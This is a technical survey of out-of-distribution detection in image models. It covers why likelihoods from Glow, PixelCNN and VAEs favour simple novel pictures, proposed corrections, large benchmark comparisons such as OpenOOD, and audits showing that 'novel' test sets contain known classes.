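The failure disappears when the datasets swap roles. A Glow model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood than house numbers. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.983 in this direction and 0.088 in the other. Reversing the score would turn 0.088 into 0.912, but detection would then fail in the direction that already works, and the detector would treat random noise as familiar.

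### Means and variances

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry with the averages and variances of the pixel values. Suppose a model has learned that a single measurement follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log-likelihood for a value x is −0.92 − x²/2, which averages −1.42 over the training data. For novel values with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the log-likelihood averages −1.04, which is higher because these values lie closer to the peak of the distribution.

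More generally, if the two sources have the same mean,

average log-likelihood of novel inputs − average log-likelihood of familiar inputs ≈ ½ × curvature × (novel variance − familiar variance),

where the curvature of the log-likelihood is negative near a peak. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less in all three color channels. In the researchers' words, the house numbers simply "sit inside of" CIFAR-10. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign of the difference.

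To test the formula, the researchers made pictures grayer, which reduces the variance of the pixels, and the likelihood rose. They also applied the formula to a version of Glow that stretches space equally around every picture. The predicted difference in likelihood was a sum of squares with positive weights, so house numbers should get a higher likelihood whatever values the network learns, and in the experiment they did. But the formula is a crude approximation, and the derivation doesn't cover ordinary Glow, PixelCNN or the VAE.

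### Simple pictures and neighboring pixels

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the failure to the simplicity of the novel pictures. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each picture was a single color, the likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose. Across twelve datasets, a picture's likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of −0.90 to −0.96 with its compressed file size. With large PNG files counted as novel, file size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 for house numbers, about as bad as Glow's 0.083.

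In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue that a flow trained on photographs ends up measuring something close to file size because of how flows are designed. In each step, a small network predicts some of the pixels from the others. The flow subtracts the prediction, multiplies the remainder by a scale factor, and adds the logarithm of that factor to the log-likelihood. If neighboring pixels predict a value to within about 0.01, the flow can multiply the remainder by 100, adding 4.6 to the log-likelihood, without pushing the result far from the center of the Gaussian. If the prediction is good only to within 0.5, a factor of 2 adds 0.7. Large patches of one color are easy to predict, so they raise the likelihood whether they belong to a house number or an airplane.

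Experiments by Schirrmeister and colleagues support this account. Flows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and a broad collection of web images ranked pictures almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. Results from a flow limited to patches of 8 by 8 pixels also closely matched those of the full model. Most of the likelihood therefore reflects local patterns common to all natural pictures rather than the objects in the training data.

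Changing the models provides stronger evidence than these correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the small networks so that they couldn't copy information from neighboring pixels. A flow trained on clothing then gave handwritten digits a lower likelihood, but one trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly too high likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the layers of Glow that process local patches with fully connected ones. The AUROC for clothing against digits rose from 0.15 to 0.81, even though the new model fit clothing much worse (4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9).

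Flows can represent the difference between datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained them to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one, but this requires having the novel pictures in advance. The researchers also trained flows on features from an ImageNet classifier. The AUROC was close to 1 with faces or house numbers as the familiar data, but only 0.73 for detecting house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. This approach also depends on labels, since the classifier was trained on a labeled dataset.

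### Probable pictures that never occur

According to another explanation, the models may be right about the density, and the mistake lies in expecting novel inputs to have a low one. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, illustrate this with a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. With 1,000 independent measurements, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the log-density of a point is

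a constant − r²/2,

where r is the point's distance from the origin. The average of r² is 1,000, so the origin lies 500 nats above the average sample (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), and its density is about 10^217 times as high. Yet r is nearly always between 29 and 34, and nobody will ever draw a sample near the origin. The density there is enormous, but the volume near the origin is so small that it holds almost none of the total probability.

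The thin shell that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. By analogy, house numbers might have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 but occupy so little volume that they are never sampled from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues adopted this explanation in a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). Their test flags inputs whose likelihood is too far above or below the training average.

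Wang and colleagues found that a simple Gaussian distribution fitted to the pixels of CIFAR-10 has the same problem as the deep models, with an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting house numbers. A particular network design is therefore less likely to be the cause. However, a fitted Gaussian also captures how neighboring pixels vary together, and flows fail because of this kind of pattern.

Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set explanation. It requires that the true source of CIFAR-10 could produce house numbers, however rarely, and they wouldn't expect one even in an infinite sample. If the two sources did overlap, no detector could separate them perfectly, and a worse model of CIFAR-10 might do better than a perfect one. They showed that a worse model can do better by treating one trained Glow model as the true source of the familiar data and fitting another to its samples. The imperfect copy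 had an AUROC of 0.98 for detecting faces, compared with 0.96 for the original.

They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 750 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence would make the set slightly more probable and keep it the same size, so neither small size nor high probability justifies flagging the all-heads sequence.

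Their own explanation is a small estimation error. Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally likely familiar pictures and 10,000 novel ones that never occur, and a model assigns slightly more than 1% of the total probability to the novel pictures, spread evenly. Each familiar picture then has a probability just under 0.00000099 and each novel one just over 0.000001, so every novel picture gets a higher probability than every familiar one. The average log-likelihood of familiar pictures falls by only about 0.01. With 100 novel pictures instead of 10,000, misassigning about 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the model would generate a novel picture only about once in 10,000 tries.

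The figures for Glow show how small such an error could be. A model trained on house numbers encodes them at 2.057 bits per dimension, or about 6,300 bits per picture, which suggests that there are roughly 2^6,300 typical house-number pictures. The model trained on CIFAR-10 gives each a probability of about 2^−7,300, so their combined probability is about 2^−1,000. The model would therefore never generate one, and its training could hardly penalize the error.

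Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the true sources overlap. The training data can't answer the question either, since Kirichenko and colleagues proved that a model can give an arbitrarily high density to any finite set of novel pictures without changing the likelihood of its training pictures. The network's design therefore strongly influences the density far from the data. This fits the evidence about neighboring pixels, which explains how a model comes to give simple pictures a high density whether or not their true density is high.

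### Repairs and their failures

Several repairs compare the model's likelihood with a reference. Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size of the picture:

score = model's bits per dimension − compressor's bits per dimension.

The score is the number of bits per dimension the model needs for a picture minus the number a compressor needs, and a high score indicates novelty. Suppose the model needs 3.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 2.4 for a house number, while the compressor needs 4.5 and 2.8. The scores are −1.0 and −0.4, so the house number looks more novel even though the model needs fewer bits for it. When Serrà and colleagues tested this score with Glow and a modern compressor, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. But the familiar pictures in this test came from the training set. When they treated new CIFAR-10 pictures as novel, the AUROC was 0.618 instead of the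 ideal 0.5, so the score partly detects whether the model has seen a picture before.

Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that this choice makes the original results hard to compare with theirs. Using PNG compression, they obtained an AUROC of 0.754 for house numbers. With the datasets swapped, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.744, because it removes the effect of complexity even where that effect helped detection.

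The reference model can be a second Glow model trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection also used for outlier exposure. Subtracting its log-likelihood from the first model's should cancel the effect of local patterns that all pictures share. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this gave an AUROC of 0.939 for house numbers but only 0.668 for CIFAR-100, whose pictures show other objects in a similar style. The two models also have to be of the same kind. When a version of PixelCNN was the reference for Glow, the AUROC for house numbers fell to 0.166. The method also needs a suitable general image collection, and this one was unusually suitable because both CIFAR datasets were drawn from it.

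Ren and colleagues' earlier likelihood ratio uses a background model trained on randomly altered copies of the familiar pictures. Xiao and colleagues found that both this ratio and the complexity correction can fail badly on VAEs. They proposed likelihood regret, which measures how much the model's likelihood for a picture rises when the code is optimized for that picture alone. A well-trained encoder should already produce a nearly optimal code for a familiar picture, but not for a novel one. The table gives AUROCs for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

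| Novel pictures | Likelihood | Complexity correction (PNG) | Ratio to background model | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.691 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Single colors | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.974 |

The complexity correction fails on noise because the VAE needs only 1.86 more bits per dimension for noise than for a CIFAR-10 picture, while the compressor's increase is larger. The corrected score therefore makes noise look more familiar than photographs. Likelihood regret doesn't fail on noise in this way, but it is weak on scenes and faces, whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10. It also depends on limiting what the detector may adjust. When Xiao and colleagues let it adjust both the code and the part of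 the network that rebuilds the picture from the code, it could fit almost any picture, and the AUROC for house numbers fell to 0.195.

Typicality tests miss novel pictures whose likelihood is average. In Serrà and colleagues' experiments, a simple two-sided test with Glow had an AUROC of 0.845 for house numbers but 0.458 for celebrity faces. In their follow-up, Nalisnick and colleagues test inputs in batches, but Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs seldom arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely novel.

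Li and colleagues add that "typical" can mean different things. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the origin is atypical in its distance from the center but typical in the average of its coordinates, which should be close to 0. A point whose coordinates are all 1 has a typical distance (31.6) and density, but the average of its coordinates is about 32 standard deviations too high.

Wang and colleagues subtract the part of each pixel value that a model can predict from earlier pixels, then check whether the remainders still show a pattern, which they shouldn't in a familiar picture. Even with a simple linear model, this test had an AUROC of 0.95 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures. The AUROC fell to 0.60 when the novel pictures came from CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to those in CIFAR-10. Adding a VAE raised it to as much as 0.84 on those classes, but in other experiments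 with closely related synthetic pictures, the test no longer consistently beat the plain likelihood. Success on house numbers may therefore show only that a detector responds to a difference in texture.

### Density is only half of the comparison

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model wouldn't solve the problem. The probability that an input is novel depends on the ratio

density of x among novel inputs / density of x among familiar inputs,

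and a generative model supplies only the lower half. In their example, familiar values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel values follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar distribution. But the ratio is exp(2x − 2), which is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, so the first value is probably novel and the second almost certainly familiar.

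A detector that uses the correct familiar density has an AUROC of 0.86 here. If its model instead has a mean far below 0, it scores higher values as less familiar, and the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible. The less accurate model gives a better detector only because the novel values lie above the familiar ones. If they lay around −2, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.08. A designer who hasn't foreseen the novel values can't know which way to shift the model.

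The density also depends on the scale used to measure the inputs, but the ratio does not. If cats' weights are spread evenly between 3 and 6 kilograms, every weight in that range has the same density. On a logarithmic scale, however, a 6-kilogram cat has twice the density of a 3-kilogram one. Zhang and colleagues reply that an input which can't occur among familiar ones has a density of zero on any scale. A perfect model of the familiar inputs would therefore be enough to detect novel ones if the two never overlapped. The disagreement is about whether they overlap, and whether a trained model can assign densities close enough to zero where it has no data.

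Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that better models of the familiar data don't reliably detect novel data better. They trained flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used CIFAR-10 as the novel data. The models that gave new faces the lowest likelihoods detected novelty poorly, but among the better models, the AUROC eventually fell as the likelihood improved. In another test, they fitted Gaussian distributions to an ImageNet classifier's features, then deliberately made the fit worse in steps, and detection improved at every step.

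They also tested a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from pictures. Its training loss measures how well it removes noise, gives an approximate bound on the likelihood, and can serve as a detection score. A Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on nature photographs but failed badly on textures. It often restored noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them, much as the VAE rebuilt house numbers.

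*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports more favorable results for diffusion models. It finds that a picture's complexity strongly affects the parts of the likelihood bound that come from low noise levels, and it proposes a likelihood ratio that corrects for this. The corrected score performed about as well as the best detectors based on other generative models. Li and colleagues tested only the uncorrected loss, so a corrected score might still catch the textures. But the corrections for Glow and VAEs worked on some pairs of datasets and failed on others, and this one may do the same.

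## Large comparisons and checks of the benchmarks

Large comparisons run many detectors under one protocol, so a method's inventors no longer choose the networks, novel images and settings used to test it. The results still depend on the test images, in which several audits have found serious faults.

### Forty methods under one protocol

*OpenOOD v1.5* covers 40 methods and four collections of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. For ImageNet, they come from SSB-hard, which contains other classes from the full ImageNet database, and from NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand. The table gives the average AUROC of some scores that work with an ordinary trained classifier. The classifier is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50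 for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ODIN | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Activation shaping | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

No method is best on every benchmark. Activation shaping is the best of these on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it improves on the softmax score by about 0.10 for far-OOD images but only 0.02 for near-OOD ones. The researchers sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how hard they were for detectors, which explains part of the gap between the two.

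The protocol rules out tuning on the test outliers by having users choose a detector's settings with separate novel images, whose classes don't appear in the tests. Under this rule, ODIN, which was originally tuned on each novel dataset, does worse than the softmax score in three of the four columns. The networks and most of the test images also differ from the original ones, so the change in tuning may not fully explain this result. The safeguard is only partial because the tuning images come from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test images. Outlier exposure benefits from a similar overlap. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it had the highest near-OOD AUROC, 0.88, but its training outliers resembled one of the near-OOD sets. Its AUROC on far-OOD images was 0.81, lower than that of several methods that use no extra images.

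A harder version of the test adds altered images of familiar classes, such as blurred photographs and drawings, and counts them as familiar. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet then falls by more than 0.10, and that of the softmax score falls from 0.76 to 0.61. The detectors tend to flag a drawing of a dog as a new class. This is sometimes useful, because the classifier's accuracy falls from 76% to 54% when the altered images are included, so it would have misclassified many of the flagged images.

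Later comparisons also found no overall winner. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 scores on two types of network, with three training methods for one of them. They used a statistical test to find which scores couldn't be distinguished from the best one. With convolutional networks, the energy score and the top logit did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on distances in feature space became more competitive as the images differed more from the training data. With fine-tuned transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure the error in reconstructing an image's features from a few main directions of variation. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces a newer method and reports that its average on the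 OpenOOD benchmarks is competitive, though it isn't the best on every dataset.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict a shortlist of scores that would suit a new network from how its training features cluster, without using any novel images. For a convolutional network of a different design, the best score on the shortlist came much closer to the best available than any single fixed choice did. But a shortlist held about 8 of the 22 scores, and a user would still have to pick one. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

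### Near-OOD images and pretraining

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes foxes from dogs, so a fox can produce much the same features as a dog. A page of handwriting differs from cats and dogs in almost every respect, and most detection scores respond to some of the differences. In 2021, the best detectors for CIFAR-100 classifiers had an AUROC of nearly 0.99 on images of house numbers but only about 0.85 on CIFAR-10. The cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 resemble the buses and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

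Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised the second figure to 0.96. They fine-tuned a transformer on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the full database of about 21,000 classes, and used the Mahalanobis distance as the score. The researchers also reached about 0.96 when they sorted the pictures by eye, which suggests how much the two collections overlap in appearance. Adding a single training image from each novel class raised the detector's AUROC to 0.987, but such images aren't available for classes that nobody has foreseen.

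ImageNet-21k includes airplanes, dogs and trucks, so the transformer had already been trained on labeled pictures of classes that were treated as novel in the test. This might explain some of the gain. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for such an effect on NINCO and found no sign that pretraining helped more with novel classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k, so better general features are also a plausible explanation. Fort and colleagues also tested a transformer pretrained without labels, which reached 0.89, compared with 0.93 for one of similar accuracy pretrained with labels.

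More pretraining data doesn't always improve detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that classifiers built on CLIP, which is trained on images and text from the web, were among the most accurate in their survey but poor at detecting novel images. In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), a very large CLIP model reached an AUROC of 0.89 on NINCO, while a much smaller network pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached 0.95. The choice of detection score may matter less as networks grow. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that simple and elaborate detectors converge in performance when they use features from large models pretrained without labels.

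Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether a good ordinary classifier is enough for detection. On small benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Across different network designs on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. They also trained a plain classifier for longer and on more varied versions of its images, and used its largest logit as the score. It beat the best specialized methods on four of six benchmarks. Their tentative explanation is that more accurate classifiers also tend to have better calibrated confidence.

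The link between accuracy and detection does not hold consistently among more accurate classifiers. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, transformers with an accuracy of 81% had no clear advantage in detection over a ResNet-50 with 76%. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. Detection improved with accuracy at first, but declined once advanced training recipes pushed accuracy above that of the standard recipe. Vaze and colleagues' result is still a good reason to compare any new detector with a well-trained plain classifier, which many earlier papers had not done.

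### Known classes among the "novel" images

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the popular test sets for ImageNet classifiers. A known class was visible in 59.5% of the clear cases from Places, a collection of scenes, and in 57% of those from Species, a collection of plants, animals and fungi. The share was 42% for SSB-hard and 26% for Textures, but only 2.5% for a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist. Some of the overlap occurs because the labels themselves overlap, as when "hayfield" counted as novel although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images contain a known object by accident, such as the zebra in a picture labeled "striped".

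These images can make a better detector look worse. Suppose 57% of a test set shows known classes. Detector A accepts 95% of those images, as it should, and 20% of the truly novel ones. Its measured FPR95 is 0.57 × 95% + 0.43 × 20%, or about 63%. Detector B recognizes fewer known objects, so it accepts only 60% of the known-class images, and it accepts 30% of the novel ones. Its measured figure is about 47%, which looks better than A's even though B wrongly accepts 50% more novel images. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of a fruit bat with oranges in the background. A transformer confidently recognized the oranges, which are a known class, and this was scored as an error. A weaker network mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and this was scored as a success.

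Removing images of known classes from Species lowered a transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points with the softmax score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, which widened the Mahalanobis distance's lead. On NINCO, whose 5,879 images all passed individual inspection, many detectors still failed to beat the softmax score consistently across networks. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance that corrects for how unusual an image is overall beat the softmax score fairly reliably.

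The audit also affects how other results should be interpreted. SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5*. If 42% of its images are not actually novel, even a detector that recognized every truly novel image would have an AUROC of only about 0.79 (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5). Some of the apparent difficulty of near-OOD detection on ImageNet therefore comes from errors in the test set. The contamination probably weakened the correlation in Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, which used the same source of novel images, because it penalizes accurate classifiers.

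Researchers still use contaminated test sets. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) report that their CLIP-based method lowers FPR95 on Places from about 44% to 36%. Bitterwolf and colleagues estimate that 59.5% of the images in Places show known classes. At that level of contamination, a detector that flagged every novel image and accepted 95% of the known ones would have an FPR95 of about 57%. The drop from 44% to 36% could therefore mean that the method catches more novel scenes, or that it rejects more pictures of known things.

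### New objects and new styles

Even a test set with no known classes can give detectors an unintended clue if its images come from a different source and look different for that reason. To avoid this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took 31,807 novel images from the same database as the familiar ones and removed classes that people could confuse with known ones. The table gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks on this set and on OpenImage-O, which comes from another source.

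| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Top logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| Activation shaping | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.760 | 0.593 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 |

Activation shaping's lead of 0.055 over the softmax score disappears on ImageNet-OOD, and none of the nine scores in the experiment beats softmax by as much as 0.01. In another test, the detectors had to distinguish sketches of known classes from ordinary photographs of new classes. Every score had an AUROC below 0.5, from 0.46 for softmax to 0.26 for nearest neighbors, so the detectors usually rated the sketch as less familiar than the photograph. Even scores from untrained networks with random weights separated blurred photographs from normal ones. The scores respond to a picture's style at least as much as to its subject.

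The two audits seem to disagree about the Mahalanobis distance, which performed better after cleaning in one and ranked near the bottom in the other. The audits used different networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues got their best results with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while the convolutional networks in the *ImageNet-OOD* experiments were trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes.

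Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found novel images in ImageNet itself. An earlier relabeling project had left 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images without a definite class. Trained annotators with search tools and a language model compared each one with similar known classes. They agreed that 655 showed something outside ImageNet's list, such as a Denison barb, a striped fish originally labeled an electric ray. Another 962 contained a known class, and the annotators couldn't determine whether the remaining 980, more than a third of the total, were novel.

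The most accurate classifier in the study, EVA02-L, had an FPR95 of 65% on the 655 images with the best of 21 detectors. The best figures for the same classifier on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD were 17% and 19%. The new set is unusually hard because people had once accepted every image in it as a member of a known class. ImageNet's training images may contain similar mistakes, in which case the classifier learned to assign such images to known classes. The result shows that detectors are far from solving the near-OOD problem when neither the source nor the style of an image reveals that it is OOD, but for these reasons it is not an estimate for novel images in general.

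### Detectors that use class names

CLIP places pictures and phrases in a shared space, so a detector can measure how similar a picture is to the name of each known class. The basic method, maximum concept matching, applies softmax to these similarities and uses the top probability as its score. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog" and 0.22 to "cat". Rozumnyi and colleagues divide similarities by 0.01 before applying softmax, which gives "dog" a probability of exp(25) / (exp(25) + exp(22)), or 95%. The detector therefore accepts the fox as a dog, for the same reason as in the earlier example of the airplane and the cat.

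A newer group of methods adds negative labels, names of things outside the known classes:

score = total for known names / (total for known names + total for negative names),

where each name contributes exp(similarity / 0.01). If "fox" is on the negative list and has a similarity of 0.27, the score drops to 12% and the detector can flag the picture. If the only negative label is "airplane", with a similarity of 0.15, the score stays above 99.9%.

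The choice of names made a large difference on the 655 images from ImageNet. The table gives the average FPR95 of eight CLIP-like models.

| Names available to the detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Known classes only (best score for each model) | 78% |
| Known classes and 5,000 dictionary words unlike them | 75% |
| Known classes and about 20 close relatives of each, listed by a language model | 59% |
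| Known classes and the true names of the novel objects | 14% |

The best single model reached 51% with generated names and 6% with the true ones. Its image features were good enough to separate nearly all the novel objects, but the detector lacked their names. In 2021, Fort and colleagues had similarly reached an AUROC of 0.948 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 by giving CLIP the names of the novel classes. Generated names do extend protection to things the designers never thought of, because a language model can list thousands of them. But they don't help when an object resembles a known class more than it resembles anything on the list.

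It is also hard to show that a model pretrained on the web has never seen a given class. Papers often call CLIP-based detection "zero-shot", but Miyai and colleagues explain that the term means only that the method uses no images from the known classes. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) points out that the pretraining data, hundreds of millions of captioned images, probably include many of the categories in the test sets. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how well a method detects objects that are also missing from the pretraining data. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) notes that benchmarks usually fix in advance what counts as novel and don't compare which concepts different pretrained models can recognize.

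*COOkeD* (2025) reports that researchers had mostly evaluated CLIP-based detectors on everyday photographs that CLIP already classifies well. Tests on specialized images give some idea of how these detectors do on content that is less typical of the web. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), three of them generally did worse than specialized detectors on industrial images of almonds. *SABRE* (2026) found a more serious failure on microscope images of tissue. Detectors based on confidence and concept matching, which had led on natural photographs, fell below an AUROC of 0.5, meaning that they usually rated ordinary tissue as stranger than real outliers. The Mahalanobis distance, applied to the same CLIP features, remained effective.

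### What an average hides

Pooled comparisons test every detector under the same conditions, so they are good at exposing claims that hold only for one network or one test set. They are much less useful for predicting how detectors will handle kinds of novel image that weren't tested, because adding detectors to a comparison doesn't add more kinds of image.

A detector with a good average score can also fail badly on particular classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues' best detector on NINCO, a pretrained transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, mostly as bagels. The network was capable of recognizing the seals, since a version trained to classify all the classes of ImageNet-21k labeled them fur seals 92% of the time.

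A model can also have similar AUROCs on two test sets but accept different shares of their novel images at a working threshold. EVA02-L's best AUROC was 0.84 on the 655 images from ImageNet and 0.83 on IN-1K-OOD, an older test set. But its best FPR95 was 65% on the ImageNet images and 48% on IN-1K-OOD.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not the distance between them. Suppose one detector scores familiar images above 0.9 and novel ones below 0.1, while another scores familiar images just above 0.5 and novel ones just below it. Both have a perfect AUROC of 1. Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 works for the first detector, but a small error in the second's threshold makes it accept novel images or reject familiar ones. They recommend reporting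 errors at one threshold, chosen without the test outliers and kept the same for every novel dataset.

Tests on photographs miss some failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested their detectors on simple artificial pictures, including plain black, white and gray ones such as a broken or covered camera might produce. With the Mahalanobis distance, a pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had one of the better averages on NINCO but accepted every black, white and gray picture as familiar. The plain softmax score on the same network rejected them all.

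## Controlled experiments on why detectors miss novel inputs

Comparisons of many detectors show how often they fail but not why. To find the causes, several research teams have changed one thing at a time, such as the color of an object or how the network was trained. In some of their experiments, the network never computed the information a detector would need. In others, the network computed it, but the detection score used it poorly.

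### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong thing. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, while logit-based scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about which of its labels to assign. Neither score shows whether the input comes from a different source, since an airplane can have features much like a cat's, and a blurred image of a dog can produce high uncertainty. They see no easy fix, because training a classifier only on familiar classes doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes other things from them.

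The simplest demonstration uses a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new pictures of these classes correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from them with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs and cats almost entirely overlapped. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labeled dogs "truck" with about the same confidence as it labeled real trucks.

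These examples show that such failures can happen, but the researchers chose the classes, and a network with more classes has to learn more features. So they also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on examples of both familiar and novel pictures. The oracle couldn't be used against unforeseen inputs because it needs examples of them in training, but its AUROC on pictures it wasn't trained on roughly indicates how well the network's features distinguish the two groups. On the harder novel sets, even the oracle couldn't separate them cleanly.

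Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is too strong. A more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. The oracle also used only the last layer before the logits, and earlier layers may keep details that the last one discards.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, irrelevant features can add enough noise to hide it. Suppose a network computes 100 unrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and airplanes differ from cats in only one of them, by 4 units. A cat's squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. An airplane's averages 116, so the two overlap heavily and the AUROC is about 0.77. Using only the relevant feature would raise the AUROC above 0.99.

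To measure this effect, Li and colleagues reduced the features to the main directions of variation in the familiar and novel pictures combined, and kept whichever number of directions gave the best detection. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the oracle. But the directions that helped a transformer detect the new objects in *ImageNet-OOD* made it worse at detecting textures and the plants in iNaturalist, so a designer can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what the novel inputs will be.

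### Ambiguous pictures and confident mistakes

Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure about them even though they are in-distribution. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these pictures and compared them with the novel pictures in *ImageNet-OOD*. Scores based on logits distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

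Krumpl and colleagues found the same confusion in their 56 versions of ResNet-50. The softmax score separated novel pictures from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 0.68. The figures for nearest neighbors were 0.89 and 0.84. GRAM, which compares feature statistics from many layers with their values in the training data, reached 0.90 in both cases. So the confusion is much weaker in some scores that don't rely on the logits.

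The opposite error occurs when a classifier is confident about a novel picture. Every logit score that Li and colleagues tested did about as well as guessing on the "striped" pictures in the Textures collection. However, some of these pictures may not be novel, like the zebra found in the earlier audit. A network that confidently recognizes a zebra has made no mistake.

Across 14 networks and three sets of novel pictures, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the largest logit, the energy and the entropy also averaged above 60%. On average, these detectors therefore missed most of the novel pictures.

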